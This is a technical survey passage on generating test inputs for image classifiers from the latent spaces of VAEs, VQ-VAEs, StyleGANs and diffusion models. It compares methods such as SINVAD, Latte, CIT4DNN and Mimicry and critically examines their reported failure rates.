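Part of the difference comes from how the rates are counted. The loop drops near-duplicate failures but still counts them among the images generated. People also removed ambiguous images, whereas the validation error includes the model's errors on such images. On Fashion-MNIST, this removal could explain the whole gap, because the rate before it was 8.2%, above the validation error.

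It can't explain the gap on MNIST, where even the apparent failures were only 0.33%. To raise that to 0.85%, the loop would have had to drop about 1,550 duplicates before reaching 1,000 failures. Byun and colleagues give neither the number of duplicates nor the distance they used to identify them. But two random points in 32 dimensions are typically about 8 apart, so near-duplicates should be rare unless that distance was large or the failures were close together.

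It seems more likely that the VAE generates too few difficult digits. It learns rare styles poorly, and it was trained on the same kind of images as the classifier, so much of its output will resemble what both models were trained on. The failure rate on generated images is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate in use, and here it would have been too low by a factor of up to four.

The failures themselves can still be useful. With 1,000 yes-or-no checks, the tester got as many as from labelling about 78,000 new real digits.

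### The pull towards the origin

Byun and colleagues justify the plausibility term with a two-dimensional example, where the normal density is 0.0585 at (1, 1) but only about 0.00002 at (3, 3). Staying near the centre makes sense in two dimensions, but their latent space had 32 dimensions, where typical points lie in a shell with a radius of about 5.7.

A coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution adds 1/√3, or about 0.58, to the plausibility term on average. A typical point in 32 dimensions therefore scores about 18.5, give or take 2. The origin scores 32, even though almost no training images lie near it.

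The plausibility term also penalizes single extreme coordinates too little. A normal density multiplies across coordinates, so one extreme value makes it tiny, but the plausibility term adds across them. Moving one coordinate from 0 to 5 makes the density about 270,000 times lower but lowers the term by only 1 of its 32 points, and moving it further reduces the term by almost nothing more. A search could therefore keep 30 coordinates plausible and raise uncertainty through extreme values in the other two. Whether this happened is unknown, but it would fit the low acceptance rates. A term that rewarded latent points at about the right distance from the origin would match the data better.

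A milder pull towards the centre does seem to help. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried it with StyleGAN2, a different kind of generative model that has its own latent vectors w. They moved each vector towards the average vector w̄ by the rule

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ = 1 changes nothing and a smaller ψ means a stronger pull. They then searched for images that the classifier got wrong and had people judge 25 per setting. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of the 25 with no pull, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the counts were 13, 17 and 16. On Fashion-MNIST nearly every image was acceptable at every setting.

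The accepted MNIST images also became more alike, as their average perceptual distance fell from 0.194 at ψ = 1 to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. With 25 images per setting, all but the largest of these differences could be due to chance. The largest suggest that a moderate pull makes tests more realistic but less varied, and that beyond some point a stronger pull reduces variety without making them more realistic.

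### SINVAD's search from a real image

SINVAD, the method of Kang and colleagues, starts from a real image instead of a random latent point and looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Let x₀ be the starting image, or seed, and let E be the encoder of an ordinary VAE without class labels. The score of a new image x, where lower is better, is

f(x) = ∞ if the classifier gives x the same class as x₀, and |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise.

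A genetic algorithm minimises this score. It makes a population of latent vectors by adding random noise to the seed's vector, decodes them and scores the images. It keeps the lowest-scoring vectors, combines pairs by joining the front of one to the back of another, adds a little noise and repeats. In the 2024 version, the algorithm also resets randomly chosen coordinates to the seed's values, which made the search converge much faster. The faster convergence matters because the MNIST VAE had 400 latent coordinates, over ten times as many as the Minnesota one.

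To show why the search should take place in the latent space, Kang and colleagues repeated a hill climb there that had produced an image without global structure when run on raw pixels. The latent search changed one coordinate at a time and reached a similar level of surprise with an image that looks like a digit. When they plotted the classifier's internal activity, the images from the pixel search fell around the edges of the training data, and those from the latent search fell closer in. This evidence consists of a few example images, but a later study with human raters points to the same conclusion.

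The genetic algorithm reaches the classifier's decision boundary. In the 2020 experiment, Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons and measured how much the predictions varied. The variation was 0.75 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 0.14 for the ordinary test images. In the 2024 version, they compared the classifier's probabilities for the two most likely classes, since a small gap means that an image is near the boundary.

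| Dataset | Gap, SINVAD images | Gap, test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.133 | 0.919 |
| ImageNet-32 (photographs shrunk to 32 × 32) | 0.042 | 0.195 |

This confirms that the search optimizes its score, but it doesn't show that the classifier is wrong on these images, because a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no correct label.

A more practical use is to look for pairs of classes that a classifier confuses. The tester picks a seed of one class and a target class, and changes the score so that only images classified as the target count. The search often fails, and the share of attempts that succeed is the pair's "class escape rate". A high rate suggests that the classifier separates the two classes poorly.

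To test this, Kang and colleagues mixed up a share α of the training labels between two classes that are normally easy to distinguish, such as 0 and 1, and trained a new classifier for each α. For α up to 0.1, the escape rate's correlation with α averaged 0.877 on MNIST, compared with 0.525 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. On ImageNet-32, with pairs such as airliner and dog, the averages were 0.829 and 0.454. For α of 0.2 and above, the two measures correlated with α about equally well.

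The search detected weak contamination that the test set mostly missed, but Kang and colleagues subtracted the escape rate of a classifier trained on clean labels. A tester who suspects the labels would not have such a classifier, and would have to decide from the escape rates alone whether a pair is suspicious or just naturally similar.

### Following the gradient

If testers can access the internals of the model under test, they can use gradients to guide the search instead of relying on trial and error. The decoder and the classifier are both differentiable, so a program can calculate which small change to the latent coordinates would most increase the classifier's error. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) used this method with a conditional VAE in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*. Their main task was GTSRB, a dataset of German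 traffic signs with 43 classes, for which the VAE had 16 latent coordinates.

For each test, the program picks a class and draws a starting point z with every coordinate between −1 and 1. At each of 20 steps, it decodes the current point, runs the classifier on the result, and moves every coordinate by 0.05 in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss on the chosen class. No coordinate may move more than 0.5 from its starting value.

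As a baseline, Speth and colleagues decoded the starting points without taking any steps. These are the shares of images that the classifier did not assign to the chosen class:

| Classifier | Random points | After gradient steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard network | 0.21% | 14.7% | 70 |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% | 75 |
| GTSRB, standard network | 7.8% | 75.9% | 10 |
| GTSRB, spatial transformer network | 1.7% | 44.2% | 25 |

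The search's success rate varied widely between signs. With the standard network, it succeeded in 99.85% of 2,000 attempts for "bicycles crossing" but in only 2.6% for "no entry" and 15.8% for "stop", two signs designed to stand out. The network tended to fail more often on signs with few training images.

The search is also fast, at about 5 milliseconds per traffic sign. Speth and colleagues calculate that it makes 10,000 MNIST tests in under 30 seconds, whereas the Minnesota group's swarm search would need nearly an hour. The Minnesota group's plain random sampling, however, took only about 11 seconds per 10,000 images.

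The ratios depend heavily on where the random points come from. Speth and colleagues varied the range of the starting coordinates for the standard GTSRB network:

| Range of each coordinate | Random points | After gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0% | 65.1% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.2% | 68.5% |
| −1 to 1 | 7.9% | 75.9% |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 18.1% | 84.1% |
| −2 to 2 | 32.8% | 89.5% |

In 16 dimensions, points with coordinates between −1 and 1 typically lie about 2.3 from the origin, while a standard normal distribution puts most points at about 4. Widening the range to about ±1.7 would reach that distance. At that range, the random failure rate would be between 18% and 33%, and the search would be three to five times better rather than ten times. The search would still have an advantage, since even the widest range gave random sampling only half the failure rate that the search achieved from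 the origin.

The top row shows that the classifier got all 43 signs right at the origin. The plausibility term in the Minnesota search rewards points for being close to the origin, so it steers the search towards the images that are easiest to classify.

Speth and colleagues count every mismatch as a failure and do not report having people check the images. They acknowledge that points far from the origin can decode into unrealistic images. In the Minnesota study, people rejected a third of the random mismatches and up to two thirds of those from the search. A search for inputs that raise the classifier's loss is probably at least as likely to find badly drawn signs, so the share of real failures among Speth and colleagues' tests could be much lower than the table suggests. They could not test a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because their conditional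 VAE produced only blurred images.

### Finding a planted fault

To help developers see what thousands of failures have in common, Speth and colleagues group the latent vectors of the difficult tests with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated points. If the latent coordinates correspond to properties like brightness or size, the images in a cluster should fail for a shared reason, and decoding the cluster's centre produces an image that illustrates it.

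To see whether this works, they planted a fault by mislabelling training images that had bright borders. The brighter the border, the more likely the image was to get a wrong label. They trained five faulty traffic sign classifiers this way, with between 2% and 30% of the training images mislabelled, and left the VAE unchanged.

The search alone revealed the fault only weakly. For the "no passing" sign and the classifier with 30% wrong labels, about 1,200 of 2,000 images from the search had bright borders, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 random images.

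Clustering did better. Speth and colleagues computed the average latent position of images with bright borders, then measured each cluster centre's distance from it as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For "no passing", every cluster from the original classifier was at least 1.09 away. The classifier with 10% wrong labels produced a cluster of 385 tests only 0.41 away, and the cluster's centre decoded into a sign with a bright surround. They report similar results on MNIST, where the planted fault was a wrong label for thick strokes.

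Speth and colleagues chose brightness and stroke thickness because the VAEs had already learned to represent them, which made this fault easy to find. The researchers also knew what to look for, whereas a developer would have to recognise the pattern from the cluster centres. Accuracy alone would have shown that something was wrong, since 10% wrong labels cut it on the test set from 89.1% to 80.8%, but it would not have pointed to bright borders, as the clusters did.

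### Moving towards anchors in a VQ-VAE

Blurred images limited both the Minnesota and the Munich groups to simple datasets. The vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), is one way to get sharper images. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, and the model replaces each vector with the nearest of the K vectors in a fixed list, the codebook. The decoder then rebuilds the image from these codebook vectors. Each image is therefore represented by a grid of whole numbers between 1 and K, which are positions in the codebook, instead of by continuous latent coordinates.

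*Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) explains that training fits the codebook along with the encoder and decoder, using a rule similar to K-means clustering. Choosing the nearest entry is a discontinuous step with no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient from the chosen entry back to the encoder as if the entry had not replaced the encoder's output. This gradient is slightly wrong but works well in practice.

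Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, built a test generator called Latte on a VQ-VAE with 512 codebook entries. It works as follows:

1. Encode a seed image that the model under test classifies correctly.
2. Pick another class at random, pick a real image from it, and encode that image as an "anchor".
3. Divide the line from the seed to the anchor into ten equal parts, and move E of them along it. The default is E = 3.
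4. Replace each vector at the new position with its nearest codebook entry, and decode.

Each anchor gives a different direction and one test, so a single seed can produce thousands of tests. Latte doesn't need gradients or repeated queries to the model, so it is fast and works when the tester can see only the model's outputs.

Duan and colleagues count a test as a failure if the model's prediction differs from its prediction on the seed or, when they test two models, if the two models disagree. They compared Latte with SINVAD and with Mimicry, which searches the latent space of a StyleGAN. All three methods started from the same 100 seeds.

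| Dataset | Model | SINVAD | Mimicry | Latte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

Latte found at least one failure for every seed, while SINVAD did so for 29% to 44% of them. Latte also took about 9 seconds per 10,000 tests on MNIST, compared with about 39 for Mimicry, and the failures it found covered a wider range of wrong classes.

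The lead over Mimicry is between 9% and 29%. The much larger lead over SINVAD is less informative, because SINVAD searches for the nearest image across the boundary rather than for as many failures as possible. Each method also used its own generative model, and Duan and colleagues describe the results as comparisons of complete pipelines, not of search strategies.

The counts are hard to turn into failure rates because it is unclear from the set-up whether they come from 10,000 tests in total or 10,000 for each of the 100 seeds. The count for LeNet-5 also changes from 2,875 in the main results to over 4,300 in a later experiment with the same default setting.

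Duan and colleagues didn't have people label these tests, but measured each test's distance from its seed using DINOv2, an existing network that turns images into feature vectors. The average distance on MNIST was 0.112 for Latte, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07, and the order was the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A small distance doesn't guarantee that the class is unchanged, since a few pixels can separate a 4 from a 9. Duan and colleagues accept this and call a changed prediction a sign of instability, not proof of an error.

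They also argue that swapping in codebook entries keeps the tests on or near the data manifold. That holds for each entry alone, but not for combinations of entries. An 8 × 8 grid with 512 possible entries in each position has about 10¹⁷³ combinations, most of which will not decode to a sensible image.

The two-model results give reason to suspect that many tests are far from ordinary data. On SVHN, the two classifiers disagreed on 4,991 of Latte's 10,000 tests, compared with 2,463 for CIT4DNN, which generates tests to cover combinations of latent ranges, and 738 for SINVAD. The classifiers were 96.17% and 95.57% accurate on the real test images, and at least one is wrong whenever they disagree, so they could disagree on at most 8.3% of those images. Latte's 50% disagreement rate means its images are either exceptionally hard or often not recognisable as one particular digit, and people would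 have to examine them to determine which.

Encoding and decoding alone can also change a prediction. When Kang and colleagues passed ImageNet-32 test images through a large VAE and changed nothing else, a ten-class classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.5%, so at least 12% of the images it had classified correctly were now misclassified. Latte compares the classifier's prediction on a decoded image with its prediction on the original seed, so it would count each of these as a failure. Duan and colleagues varied the size of the move from E = 1 to E = 5 but give no results for E = 0, which would show how many of the failures come from the VQ-VAE's reconstruction alone.

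## Generating tests for feature combinations and rare inputs

SINVAD and Latte look for failures around individual seed images, so their test suites are not guaranteed to cover the latent space. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) choose cells in the latent space so that one test in each brings three-way coverage to 100%. They can also restrict the tests to regions where the generative model rarely places inputs, and they report that the models under test fail more often there.

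### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table with one column for each coordinate and one row for each test. Each entry is a range, and in any t columns, every possible combination of ranges appears in at least one row. Take three latent coordinates, each cut into a low and a high range, with t = 2. The full grid has 2³ = 8 cells, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
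| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | high | high |
| 3 | high | low | high |
| 4 | high | high | low |

Any two columns contain low-low, low-high, high-low and high-high once each. There are 12 pairs of values to cover and each test covers three, so covering them all takes at least four tests. If a classifier fails whenever z₁ is high and z₃ is low, test 4 will reveal it, but none of these tests will reveal a failure that occurs only when all three variables are high.

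The saving grows with the number of coordinates. The VAE that Dola and colleagues used for MNIST has nine useful coordinates, and dividing each into 20 ranges gives a full grid of 512 billion cells. Their three-way array has about 14,700 rows. Any such array must have at least 20³ = 8,000 rows. The smallest one is hard to find, so they use a greedy algorithm, which isn't guaranteed to find it.

According to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), combinatorial testing relies on set theory, whereas machine learning traditionally uses probability. Combinatorial testing counts each combination once, however common it is. CIT4DNN's ranges are equally likely under a normal distribution, so its ordinary suites still resemble random samples, but its suites of rare inputs do not.

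### From a row to an image

CIT4DNN takes its ranges and shells from input distribution coverage, the measure that Dola and colleagues had developed earlier. It works in five steps:

1. Cut each latent coordinate into equally likely ranges.
2. Choose a range of probability, such as the central 99%, and convert it into the inner and outer radius of a shell.
3. Build a covering array from rows whose cells reach the shell, leaving out combinations that no point in the shell can have.
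4. Pick a random point in each row's cell. If it misses the shell, use a constraint solver to find a point that lies in both.
5. Decode the points into images.

The published example has two coordinates, cuts at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and a shell between radii 2.898 and 3.255. The four central cells don't reach the shell, so they can't be rows. Suppose a row requires z₁ between −0.67 and 0 and z₂ above 0.67, and the random point falls short of the shell. The solver then looks for squares v₁ and v₂ that satisfy

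v₁ ≤ 0.67², v₂ ≥ 0.67², and 2.898² ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 3.255²

Using squares makes the constraints linear and therefore easier to solve. One solution is v₁ = 0.04 and v₂ = 9. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the point (−0.2, 3.0). The example's array, with t = 1, has six rows, though four of them cover every range of both coordinates.

The array depends on the number of coordinates but not on what they represent, so testers can reuse it with any VAE that has the same number. They can also generate more tests with little computation by reordering the array's columns. The new array is still valid because the order of the coordinates affects neither the coverage rule nor the distance from the origin.

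### What counts as rare

To generate rare inputs, the tester moves the shell. In the nine dimensions used for MNIST, the central 99% of points lie at distances of 1.3 to 4.9 from the origin. The study's rarest setting covers points outside the central 99.99% but inside the central 99.9999%, and its outer shell runs from about 5.95 to 6.8.

The same setting has an inner shell, between about 0.44 and 0.75, because few random points land that close to the origin. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023), the thesis version of the method, describes building one array for each shell. Inner points are rare in random sampling, but they tend to decode into very typical images. The traffic-sign classifier that Speth and colleagues tested got all 43 signs right at the origin.

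The published test counts don't fit two full arrays for the rare tests. With SVHN's 30 coordinates, nearly every three-way combination is possible in either shell, so two arrays should need about twice as many tests as one. But the study reports 29,717 rare tests and 29,702 ordinary ones, so it is unclear how many rare tests came from each shell.

In the outer shell, a covering array also forces some points to have one or two unusually large coordinates. A random point at radius 6 in nine dimensions has coordinates of about 2 in size, but some rows of the array keep most coordinates in ordinary ranges, so the remaining one or two must supply most of the distance. In a row that Dola uses as an example, eight of the nine coordinates can add at most 6.9 to the squared distance, and the shell requires about 35.4. The ninth coordinate must then be at least 5.3 from zero, which happens about once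 in ten million draws from a standard normal distribution.

Inputs that are rare under the VAE also may not be rare in the world. Dola and colleagues motivate rare tests with a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. If the training data contain no such scene, nothing in training would lead the VAE to learn a coordinate for it, and moving outwards in the latent space only exaggerates the features it did learn. Rarity under the VAE also depends on who collected the data. For example, crossed sevens are unusual in American handwriting but common in much of Europe.

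### Variety and speed

Dola and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and two steering datasets, TaxiNet's runway images and Udacity's simulated road images. They compared three kinds of VAE for each dataset and chose a two-stage VAE that learns its own noise level. Images from the ordinary shell scored about as well for realism as random images from the same VAE. But that VAE was sometimes poor. By a nearest-neighbour measure, only 27% of real Udacity images had a generated image close to them, compared with 75% for MNIST.

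The CIT4DNN paper measured variety using maps of boldness, discontinuity and rotation for MNIST digits. It compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of the DeepHyperion tool that fills such maps. DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour, while CIT4DNN took less than two minutes for each of its suites. CIT4DNN's rare tests filled more of the maps than its ordinary ones, and the two together filled more than DeepHyperion-CS did. But unreadable shapes can also fill cells in these maps.

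Random sampling needed nearly 100,000 images per dataset to reach full three-way coverage of the ordinary shell, while CIT4DNN needed 13,500 to 29,700. The gap was much larger for rare inputs. On MNIST, random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour, kept the 158,000 that landed in the rare shells, and reached 88% coverage. CIT4DNN reached 100% with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds.

This makes random sampling look worse than it needs to. The direction of a normally distributed point is independent of its distance from the origin, so a program can draw one point and rescale it to any distance, without discarding any. The comparison also measures only coverage, which CIT4DNN maximizes by design, so it doesn't show that a covering array finds more failures than the same number of random points from the same shell.

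Dola and colleagues compared how many failures CIT4DNN and SINVAD found on ordinary MNIST inputs. SINVAD found 842 in five hours, compared with 671 for one CIT4DNN array. Adding a second array with reordered columns raised CIT4DNN's count to 1,339, and generating both took 50 seconds.

### Do rare inputs fail more often?

CIT4DNN's images have no intended label and no seed image to compare with. For the classification tasks, Dola and colleagues therefore counted a failure when two models trained on the same data disagreed. For steering, the two outputs had to have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. These are the shares of tests on which the models disagreed, calculated from average counts over ten runs with 20 ranges and t = 3:

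| Dataset | Central 99% | 99% to 99.99% | 99.99% to 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 11.3% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The failure rate almost quadrupled from the ordinary region to the rarest on MNIST. It rose by about a third on SVHN and TaxiNet and by a tenth on Fashion-MNIST, and it didn't rise on Udacity. Dola and colleagues say the results suggest that failures become denser as inputs become rarer. That is true of four of the five datasets, but the effect is large only on MNIST.

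Even in the ordinary column, the models disagreed more often than is possible on real test images given their accuracy, as they did on Latte's tests. The disagreement rates were 5.2% on MNIST (against a limit of 2.4%), 18.6% on SVHN (8.3%), and 24.4% on Fashion-MNIST (14.2%). Something about the generated images other than rarity, such as blur or ambiguous shapes, was already causing disagreements.

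The decoder is probably even less reliable in the outer shell. If MNIST's 60,000 training images followed the normal distribution exactly, only about three would lie there, so the decoder has to extrapolate. Disagreements would increase with distance if the images got worse, if the classifiers struggled with rare but clear digits, or both.

Dola and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They checked realism only in the ordinary shell, using automatic scores and their own inspection of samples, and nobody labelled the images on which the models disagreed. They expect that moving too far out will produce images unlike the training data, and they leave estimating how far a tester can go to later work. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* likewise notes that black-box methods often struggle to keep inputs meaningful, particularly when they manipulate latent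 spaces.

People could label a few hundred images from each shell to show how many disagreements involve a recognisable digit. Testers could also avoid the decoder by encoding real test images, sorting them by distance from the origin and comparing the error rates. The labelling would require no new training, since the code and trained models are public, according to ICSE's *Artifact of CIT4DNN* (2024).

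It is still plausible that rare inputs cause more failures. Speth and colleagues' network tended to fail more often on traffic signs with few training images. But CIT4DNN's experiments don't establish how much of the increase in failures on MNIST comes from rarity and how much from bad images.

### Later evidence

One later result suggests the opposite. When Merabishvili and colleagues pulled latent vectors in StyleGAN2 towards the average, the search also needed fewer starting points for each failure that people accepted on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accepted failures rose from 2.2% of starting points with no pull to 4.4% at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, they rose from 4.7% to 13.5% at ψ = 0.5. Fashion-MNIST showed no clear trend. The study is small, with only two assessors, and it used a different generator and search, but it did have people check the images.

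Duan and colleagues reran CIT4DNN in 2026 as a baseline for Latte, with 10,000 tests per dataset and models of similar accuracy. The models disagreed on 7.2% of the tests for MNIST, 27.0% for Fashion-MNIST and 24.6% for SVHN, all within the range of the original results. This suggests the original rates are reproducible, but Duan and colleagues also used disagreement between models as their only check.

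Latte produced more disagreements on all three datasets, including 27.6% on MNIST. Duan and colleagues object that CIT4DNN spreads its tests over many combinations and so places fewer of them near inputs on which the model is uncertain. This is accurate, but CIT4DNN is designed to generate tests without using the model under test. A method that spreads tests evenly should find fewer failures than one that moves inputs toward another class, but a tester may still want the even spread.

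A more fundamental limit is that the combinations have no names. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with CIT4DNN, lets the tester write the combination down as a requirement, for example that the system shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The method finds training images that meet the condition, adapts a text-to-image model to them, and generates new images of the same situation. A test fails if the system accelerates, so the method doesn't need a second model.

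Mozumder and colleagues tried this on 23 requirements across four datasets. The method tests the few combinations that someone considered important more closely, instead of covering every combination evenly. A generated image can still fail to show the condition it was meant to show. For example, the vehicle might appear in the next lane, in which case accelerating might be correct.

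## Using GANs and diffusion models for larger images and other data

SINVAD, CIT4DNN and the Minnesota group's generator all generate images with a VAE, and the blur VAEs produce kept most of that work to small, simple pictures. Newer test generators replace the VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model, both of which can produce sharper images. Latte, which Duan and colleagues built on a VQ-VAE, also handles ImageNet, so the limit applies to plain VAEs, not to every encoder-decoder model. Diffusion models have drawbacks, though: they can take one or two seconds per image, and one trained on pictures from the web may generate scenes that the model under test will never receive in use.

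### StyleGAN's latent space

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a random vector z into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Neither is trained on pixel-by-pixel error, so training doesn't reward the generator for averaging several possible images, as it does a VAE's decoder. Averaging would blur edges, which would make generated images easier for the discriminator to detect.

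GANs can be unstable to train and sometimes fail to generate whole kinds of image. A standard GAN also has no encoder, so a tester can generate new tests from its latent space but can't directly look up where an existing test suite lies in it. The coverage measures built on VAEs require that lookup.

In an ordinary GAN, a small change to z can alter the image erratically. StyleGAN passes z through a mapping network to produce an intermediate latent vector w, which a synthesis network turns into an image. This vector has several layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. "Style mixing" combines layers from two images. For example, giving a blue car the last layers of a white truck mainly changes the car's colour. A class-conditional StyleGAN also takes a class label, so the tester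 can specify a car.

### Mimicry's search for the decision boundary

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, used style mixing to find images that a classifier considers equally likely to belong to two classes. Their tool, Mimicry, works as follows:

1. Generate an image of a chosen class, say 5. If the classifier gets it wrong, discard it and draw another.
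2. Look up the classifier's second choice, say 6, and generate an image of that class.
3. Mix the two latent vectors, s for the 5 and t for the 6, with a separate weight κ for each layer: w′ = κs + (1 − κ)t.
4. Run the classifier on the mixed image, and let an evolutionary algorithm adjust the weights to minimise |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two classes.

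Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06 give a score of 0.875, while 0.49 and 0.47 give 0.02. A second objective rewards weights that differ from those already tried. The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients, and it runs the classifier up to 15,000 times for each test.

Step 1 discards images that might be useful. If the generator was given the label 5 and the classifier predicts a different label, the image is an apparent failure of the kind that random sampling collects.

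The StyleGANs generated small images well. Their FID scores were 0.91 on MNIST and 2.34 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 8.80 and 23.86 for the Minnesota group's VAEs, although the two groups may not have computed the score the same way. Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD on five datasets. For ImageNet, they used only ten classes, at 128 × 128 pixels. A test "escapes" if the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two, which makes the test useless for studying that class's boundary.

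| Dataset | Escaped, Mimicry | Escaped, SINVAD | Seconds per 15,000 steps, Mimicry | Seconds per 15,000 steps, SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 1% | 79 | 3.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 5% | 77 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 1% | 23% | 78 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 30% | 81 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 7% | 59% | 413 | 7.8 |

Mimicry is much slower but stays on target. On the two photographic datasets, SINVAD mostly blurred the starting image and stopped early.

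Whether a boundary image reveals a weakness depends on what people see in it. On MNIST, people saw the original digit in 46% of judgements and the target digit in 42%. They were split about as evenly as the classifier, which suggests that its boundary lies roughly where it should. On CIFAR-10, people saw the original class in 47% of judgements and the target in only 9%. That looks more like a real weakness, because the classifier was split between two classes when people seldom saw the target. On ImageNet the figures were 19% and 6%, so most judgements named neither class. For SINVAD's blurred ImageNet images, people saw the original class slightly more often, in 24% of judgements. The study used only ten images per tool and dataset, so these percentages are rough.

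Mixing whole layers also makes it hard to say what caused a failure. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) criticises Mimicry for changing relevant and irrelevant features together. It presents Detect, which changes one feature at a time in S-space, a StyleGAN latent space that separates features better.

### Pulling latent points towards the average

Merabishvili and colleagues tried StyleGAN2 with truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards the average latent vector. A smaller ψ again means a stronger pull. They compared three ways of using truncation.

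With fixed truncation, the program applies the same ψ to every starting point. It then mixes in features of a rival class, using a binary search to find the smallest amount that changes the classifier's answer. It keeps the result only if its structural similarity to the unmixed image meets a threshold of 0.95 (1 means identical), so these tests involve small changes.

Adaptive truncation is meant to keep starting points that the program would otherwise reject because the classifier mislabels the image or has low confidence in its label. The program lowers ψ in steps, from 1 to as low as 0.5, until the image passes, then continues with the same mixing search.

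The third method, truncation alone, skips the mixing. The program takes a correctly classified image and lowers ψ until the classifier changes its answer.

Two people judged 25 tests per setting, and diversity is the average perceptual distance between the accepted images.

| Dataset | Method | Starting points used | Accepted, out of 25 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 |
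| MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 |
| MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 |
| MNIST | Truncation alone | 499 | 19 | 0.156 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, no truncation | 431 | 23 | 0.240 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.214 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Truncation alone | 93 | 25 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, no truncation | 275 | 13 | 0.424 |
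| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 |
| CIFAR-10 | Truncation alone | 266 | 16 | 0.386 |

The fixed pull reduced diversity on all three datasets. Adaptive truncation largely avoided this, probably because it left good starting points unchanged. On MNIST, it needed a third as many starting points as mixing without truncation, and 12 of its 15 accepted tests came from rescued points. On CIFAR-10, adaptive truncation made almost no difference.

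One can compare how many failures the methods expose by dividing accepted tests by starting points. The study's "fault rate" column contains this ratio, although the text defines a fault rate as the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio is 27% for truncation alone and 13% for the best mixing setting, which contradicts the abstract's claim that mixing detects more faults than truncation alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, truncation alone has a higher ratio than mixing without truncation but a lower one than the best mixing setting.

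It is surprising that truncation alone works, since moving towards the average should make an image more typical and easier to classify. Perhaps the average covers every class, so moving towards it also weakens the features that distinguish the image's own class.

### What a search can change in a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a real image and adds random noise in many small steps, until almost nothing but noise remains:

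xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + εₙ, with each εₙ drawn from a normal distribution.

In a diffusion model, a network learns to predict the noise in an image (or the clean image) at each step. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove the noise step by step. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this in the compressed space of an encoder and decoder, which reduces computation enough to make large images practical. Text-to-image versions also take a written prompt, which the network uses at every step.

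A tester can intervene at several points:

- Change the starting noise and keep the prompt, which gives another image of the same description.
- Change the prompt, or the "guidance scale", which sets how closely the image must follow it.
- Add a correction to the denoising steps themselves.
- Fine-tune the network on chosen images before generating anything.

The starting noise resembles a VAE's latent vector but is much larger. For Stable Diffusion it contains 16,384 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A search still benefits because most starting points lead to a plausible image, but it no longer has fewer numbers to search. Dividing the space into ranges and counting combinations would also be far harder than with a VAE's few dozen coordinates.

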